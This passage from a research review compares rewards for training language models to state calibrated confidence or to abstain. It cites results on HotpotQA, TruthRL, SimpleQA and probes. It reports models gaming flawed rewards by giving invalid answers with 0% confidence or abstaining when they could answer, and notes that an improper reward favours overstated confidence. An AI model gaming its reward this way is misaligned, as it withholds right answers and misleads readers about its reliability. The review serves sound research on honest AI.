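Doubling the Brier weight reduced the model's right answers by 16% where it had both sources and by 53% where it had neither. This roughly matches the theory's prediction, since the model gains most by giving up on questions it would probably get wrong.

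Training doesn't always lead a model to exploit the loophole. On DeepMath-103K, both badly weighted rewards drove accuracy almost to zero, but on Big-Math the double-weighted Brier score made hardly any difference, even on the hardest problems. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA with the logarithmic score, and it still reached 59.5% accuracy. In a toy task, where the model had to guess the next draw from a lottery with five unknown probabilities, the same reward led it to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time.

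A wrong answer with 0% confidence is close to an abstention, and Tan and colleagues saw models write "Unknown" with confidence 0. A reader who accepts only answers with confidence above 80% loses nothing when a model abstains on a question it had a 30% chance of getting right. But the models also abstained when they had all the evidence for a right answer, and a model that stops attempting hard questions can't learn to answer them.

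### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues argue that even a well-designed combined reward creates a conflict. If a model is overconfident and is more confident in its right responses than its wrong ones, making right responses more likely raises its average confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it. They prove that the two training directions then have a negative inner product, meaning that they point against each other.

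The proof leaves something out. It counts how a training step changes the model's confidence but treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed. Raising accuracy also narrows the gap. Let $r$ be the share of responses to a question that are right, and let $s_1$ and $s_0$ be the average confidence of right and wrong responses. A small step in the direction that raises accuracy changes the two quantities in these proportions:

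$$\text{accuracy: } r(1-r) \qquad\qquad \text{confidence: } r(1-r)(s_1 - s_0)$$

Since $s_1 - s_0$ can't exceed 1, confidence can't rise faster than accuracy, and the gap doesn't widen. So there is no conflict on a single question if calibration error means the distance between average confidence and accuracy. There can still be a conflict across questions, because the model uses the same weights for all of them and confidence learned on easy questions can spread to hard ones.

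In the experiments, the calibration reward more often caused a small loss of accuracy than a large one. It lowered accuracy on the training task by 0.2 to 0.9 points in Damani and colleagues' four comparisons. Tan and colleagues found differences of about two points or less with the same reward.

Ma and colleagues' own results look worse at first. On the AIME 2024 competition, Qwen3-8B solved 40.0% of problems after correctness-only training and 32.8% with the calibration reward. But the competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two of them. The calibration reward also lost on AIME 2025 and won on the other three test sets, for an average of 56.5% against 57.4%. (Without having to state its confidence, the correctness-only model averaged 60.4%.)

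Their remedy is to split each response into two parts. The reasoning and answer receive the usual correctness reward, the confidence statement receives a calibration reward, and each reward applies only to the tokens in its own part. This gave 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128. Without the split, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. This comparison is better evidence for separating the two rewards than the proof is.

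Damani and colleagues had less success with a similar split. They trained only the analysis and confidence statement of a model that had already finished correctness-only training. Accuracy held at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. The timing may explain the difference. Ma and colleagues trained both parts together from the start, while Damani and colleagues began with a model that already stated near-certainty almost always and so produced few cautious statements to reinforce.

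The separate confidence reward is also flawed, because it isn't a proper scoring rule. It penalizes the absolute distance between stated confidence and a target that blends the group's accuracy with the response's own correctness. With an equal blend and a 70% chance of being right, the target is 85% when the answer is right and 35% when it is wrong. A model that can't tell whether its answer is right minimizes its expected penalty by stating 85%. Nearly all the calibration error that remained after this training was overconfidence.

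### Penalizing wrong answers

An error penalty leaves stated confidence alone and changes what a wrong answer costs. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$, then answering earns $p - L(1-p)$ on average. That is better than abstaining when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to a threshold $t$ and solving for $L$ gives the earlier formula, $L = t/(1-t)$. A 50% threshold needs a penalty of 1, a 75% threshold needs 3 and a 90% threshold needs 9. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, note that awarding $t$ for an abstention and 0 for an error creates the same incentive. The two versions produce identical updates in GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation removes the difference.

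The penalty also provides a training signal on questions the model always gets wrong, because "I don't know" scores higher than a wrong answer.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the version with a penalty of 1 in *TruthRL*. They trained two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other datasets, with and without retrieved documents. For comparison, they trained models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, which amounts to correctness-only training. The figures are averages per 100 questions.

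| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | none | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| | correctness-only | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| | error penalty | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no documents | none | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| | correctness-only | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| | error penalty | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with documents | none | 38.6 | 46.5 | 14.9 |
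| | correctness-only | 47.9 | 50.1 | 2.0 |
| | error penalty | 37.6 | 14.6 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no documents | none | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| | correctness-only | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| | error penalty | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

Correctness-only training almost eliminated abstention, as expected from the argument about guessing. Without documents, it led to more wrong answers than no training. For Llama with documents, the error penalty reduced wrong answers by 29 per 100 questions and right answers by 8.

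The strict reader from the earlier examples, who loses 4 points per error and accepts every answer, would score −139 points with the correctness-only Llama and −31 with the penalized one. This reader would still do better to ignore the model, because a penalty of 1 trains it to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, and the reader needs it to be 80% sure.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If the reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $a$ for an abstention, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being right is above $(1+a)/2$.

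| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Total if an error costs 1 | Total if an error costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | +31 | −50 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | +37 | −21 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | +35 | −13 |

They conclude that a reward of 0 works best, but they measure this by right answers minus wrong ones, which is the same as the reward they call best. The strict reader would prefer 0.5.

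Error penalties can make a model abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) reports that a fixed penalty can cause so much abstention early in training that the model never recovers. At that stage, most of the groups that affect abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so nearly every update favors abstaining. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives an abstention a reward of 1, the same as a right answer. A model could therefore get full reward without ever answering, but in practice Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one dataset and 27.5% in another. The paper's explanation is that keeping confident right answers and replacing doubtful ones with abstentions requires the least change in behavior.

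Learning when to abstain doesn't teach a model how confident to be in each answer. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 0.5 points for abstaining, then told it to answer every question and state its confidence. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31 and its AUROC was 0.61, compared with 0.03 and 0.69 for a model trained with the calibration reward.

An error penalty partly accounts for the reader by representing the harm a mistake does. But it assumes that a mistake harms every reader equally and that readers believe every answer the model gives. An answer that barely clears the confidence threshold can sound just as certain as one far above it.

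### Telling the model what an error costs

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, an approach they call an open rubric. The model can then guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise abstain.

Four frontier models of early 2026 answered the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA. The test also included a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Except in the accuracy columns, the table scores a right answer as 1, an abstention as 0 and a wrong answer as −1.

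| Model | Accuracy: no rubric | Accuracy: no rubric, safeguard | Score: no rubric | Score: open rubric | Score: open rubric, safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers every model's accuracy score, so a developer trying to raise benchmark scores would leave it out. With an open rubric, however, it helps every model. Stating the penalty also helped on its own, most of all for Grok 4.

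The models still guessed too much. When the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. They responded to the size of the penalty but overestimated their chances of being right.

Kalai and colleagues also report that the safeguard raised accuracy when the rubric set no penalty. For that condition, however, they changed the safeguard so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The gain therefore doesn't show that abstaining is compatible with higher accuracy. The experiment shows what a developer would have reason to adopt under each way of scoring, but it didn't involve training a model.

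The idea can also be used in training. *TIAR* (2026) describes work by Wu and colleagues (2026) in which the user states a risk level $t$ between 0 and 1, and abstaining earns a reward of $2t - 1$. But users rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge.

A stated probability gets around this, because readers can apply their own thresholds to it. In fact, Damani and colleagues' reward is an average of error-penalty rewards over many thresholds. Suppose readers' thresholds $t$ follow the density $2(1-t)$, and each reader accepts an answer if the stated confidence $c$ is above $t$. The average rewards for a right and a wrong answer are

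$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -c^2$$

These are the values of $o - (c-o)^2$ for $o = 1$ and $o = 0$. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging over thresholds in this way creates no incentive for deliberate errors, whatever the weights.

The calibration reward therefore implies a reader who takes the stated confidence at face value and ignores the rest of the response. It also implies mostly lenient readers, since only 4% of the weight falls on confidence thresholds above 80%. Tan and colleagues tested a reward that spreads the weight evenly, which puts 20% above 80%. Compared with correctness-only training, accuracy was similar on three datasets but fell by 13 to 20 points on DeepMath-103K. Giving strict readers more weight may therefore reduce accuracy on hard material, though one dataset and one small model aren't enough evidence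 to be sure.

### Estimating confidence afterwards

A good defense of correctness-only training is that it doesn't have to produce useful confidence on its own. A developer can first make the model as accurate as possible and then train a separate estimator to judge how likely each answer is to be right. The second step can't harm accuracy or reward a deliberate error.

Damani and colleagues trained two kinds of separate estimator to predict whether their correctness-only models' answers were right. The first, a classifier, is a second 7-billion-parameter model that reads the question and the finished solution. The other, a probe, is much smaller, a single linear layer that reads the first model's internal state.

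| Source of confidence | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: ECE | New datasets: AUROC | New datasets: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | Mathematics: ECE | New datasets: AUROC | New datasets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| classifier, log loss | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| classifier, Brier loss | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
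| calibration reward, stated number | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

The classifiers did well on the kind of question they had trained on. In mathematics they separated right answers from wrong better than the model trained with the calibration reward did (0.78 against 0.67), although that model caught up when it was shown 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis beforehand. Correctness-only training had left the stated confidence useless, but a second model could recover much of the missing information from the question and solution.

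A second model of the same size can check a solution using its own knowledge, so this result doesn't prove that the first model could identify which of its answers were doubtful. The probe, which used only the first model's internal state, did much worse.

On new datasets the classifiers lost most of their advantage, and they require the developer to train and run two large models. Smaller classifiers take less compute, but Damani and colleagues found that those with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did better when their input included the doubts written by the calibration-trained model (with its confidence number removed). At 7 billion parameters the doubts made little difference. A weaker judge needs the model to point out weak points that a more capable judge can find from the solution alone. Readers who can't check an answer themselves may be more like the weaker judge.

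Calibration training can work with few graded answers. In *Annotation-Efficient Honesty Alignment via Confidence Elicitation and Calibration*, Ni, Bi and colleagues first train a model's confidence to match the agreement among its own repeated answers, which requires no answer key. They then use graded answers to correct that confidence. About 1,000 graded answers, or 0.18% of the full set, gave close to the best result.

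Other comparisons differ on how well separate estimators work. Ma and colleagues added a small classifier to their correctness-only model, and its average AUROC was only 0.575. They conclude that correctness-only training distorts the model's internal representations too much to repair later. But the classifier's inputs were statistics about token probabilities, and the plain probability of the response had an AUROC of 0.749 in the same model, so the classifier failed to use information that was available.

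Wang and colleagues got the opposite result. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model for correctness, fitted a two-layer probe to it, and compared it with a second copy of the same starting model trained with Damani and colleagues' reward.

| Test | Accuracy: correctness-only | Accuracy: calibration reward | ECE: correctness-only with probe | ECE: calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
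| five mathematics sets, average | 62.1% | 61.0% | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 38.0% | 36.1% | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 49.0% | 49.5% | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| GPQA (science) | 36.0% | 17.3% | 0.05 | 0.52 |

This is the best evidence for training for accuracy first, because the probe takes little compute and its advantage held on new kinds of question. The GPQA row exaggerates the advantage, though the probe still does better when that row is excluded. A score of 17% on four-way multiple choice is below chance, which suggests a problem with the answer format. Damani and colleagues saw something similar in a model they had trained on mathematics. It put stray numbers where its answer should go, and adding one line to the prompt fixed most of the problem.

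Wang and colleagues don't report AUROC, so it is less clear whether the probe or stated confidence better separates correct answers from wrong ones. They used both to weight votes among repeated answers, and neither helped much. Weighting by the probe raised the correctness-only model's accuracy from 71.9% to 72.3%, and weighting by stated confidence lowered the other model's from 68.3% to 67.5%.

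An estimator's number is separate from the response, so it doesn't change how confident the response sounds. The model may still write "It's Sydney, no doubt about it" while the estimator gives that answer a 30% chance of being correct. Software can act on the 30% by withholding the answer or sending it to a person. A reader shown both would have to decide which to believe. The developer could have the model reword its answer to fit the estimate. The simulation by Steyvers and colleagues suggests this would help, but none of these experiments tried it.

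### Scoring a number or scoring the reader

Scoring rules, error penalties and separate estimators need only an answer key, while reader-based training also needs a model of the reader. Listener-aware training scores whether a simulated reader accepts the answer, and Band and colleagues' method scores the probability that a simulated reader assigns to the correct answer.

Suppose a model gives an answer with a 60% chance of being right, states 60%, and adds fluent detail that leaves the reader 85% sure. A Brier score on the stated number is 0.24 on average, the lowest possible for that answer. A Brier score on the reader's belief is

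$$(0.85 - 0.60)^2 + 0.60 \times 0.40 \approx 0.30$$

Only a score on the reader's belief rewards the model for dropping the misleading detail. The same applies to abstaining. Kalai and colleagues point out that some users disregard low-confidence warnings, and for them withholding a doubtful answer may be safer than giving it with an accurate confidence of 10%. A calibration score can't capture that difference because it doesn't measure what the user did.

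Scoring the number has the advantage that the model can't exploit a simulated reader's quirks.

No study covered here compares the two approaches on readers' decisions. Damani and colleagues cite listener-aware training but leave it out of their baselines, as do Ma, Wang, Wei and their colleagues. The closest is the earlier comparison by Li and colleagues, whose own method uses a version of the Brier score, but they graded only the models' stated ratings. A fairer test would train copies of one model both ways, show the full responses to people who don't know the answers, and count which answers they accept.
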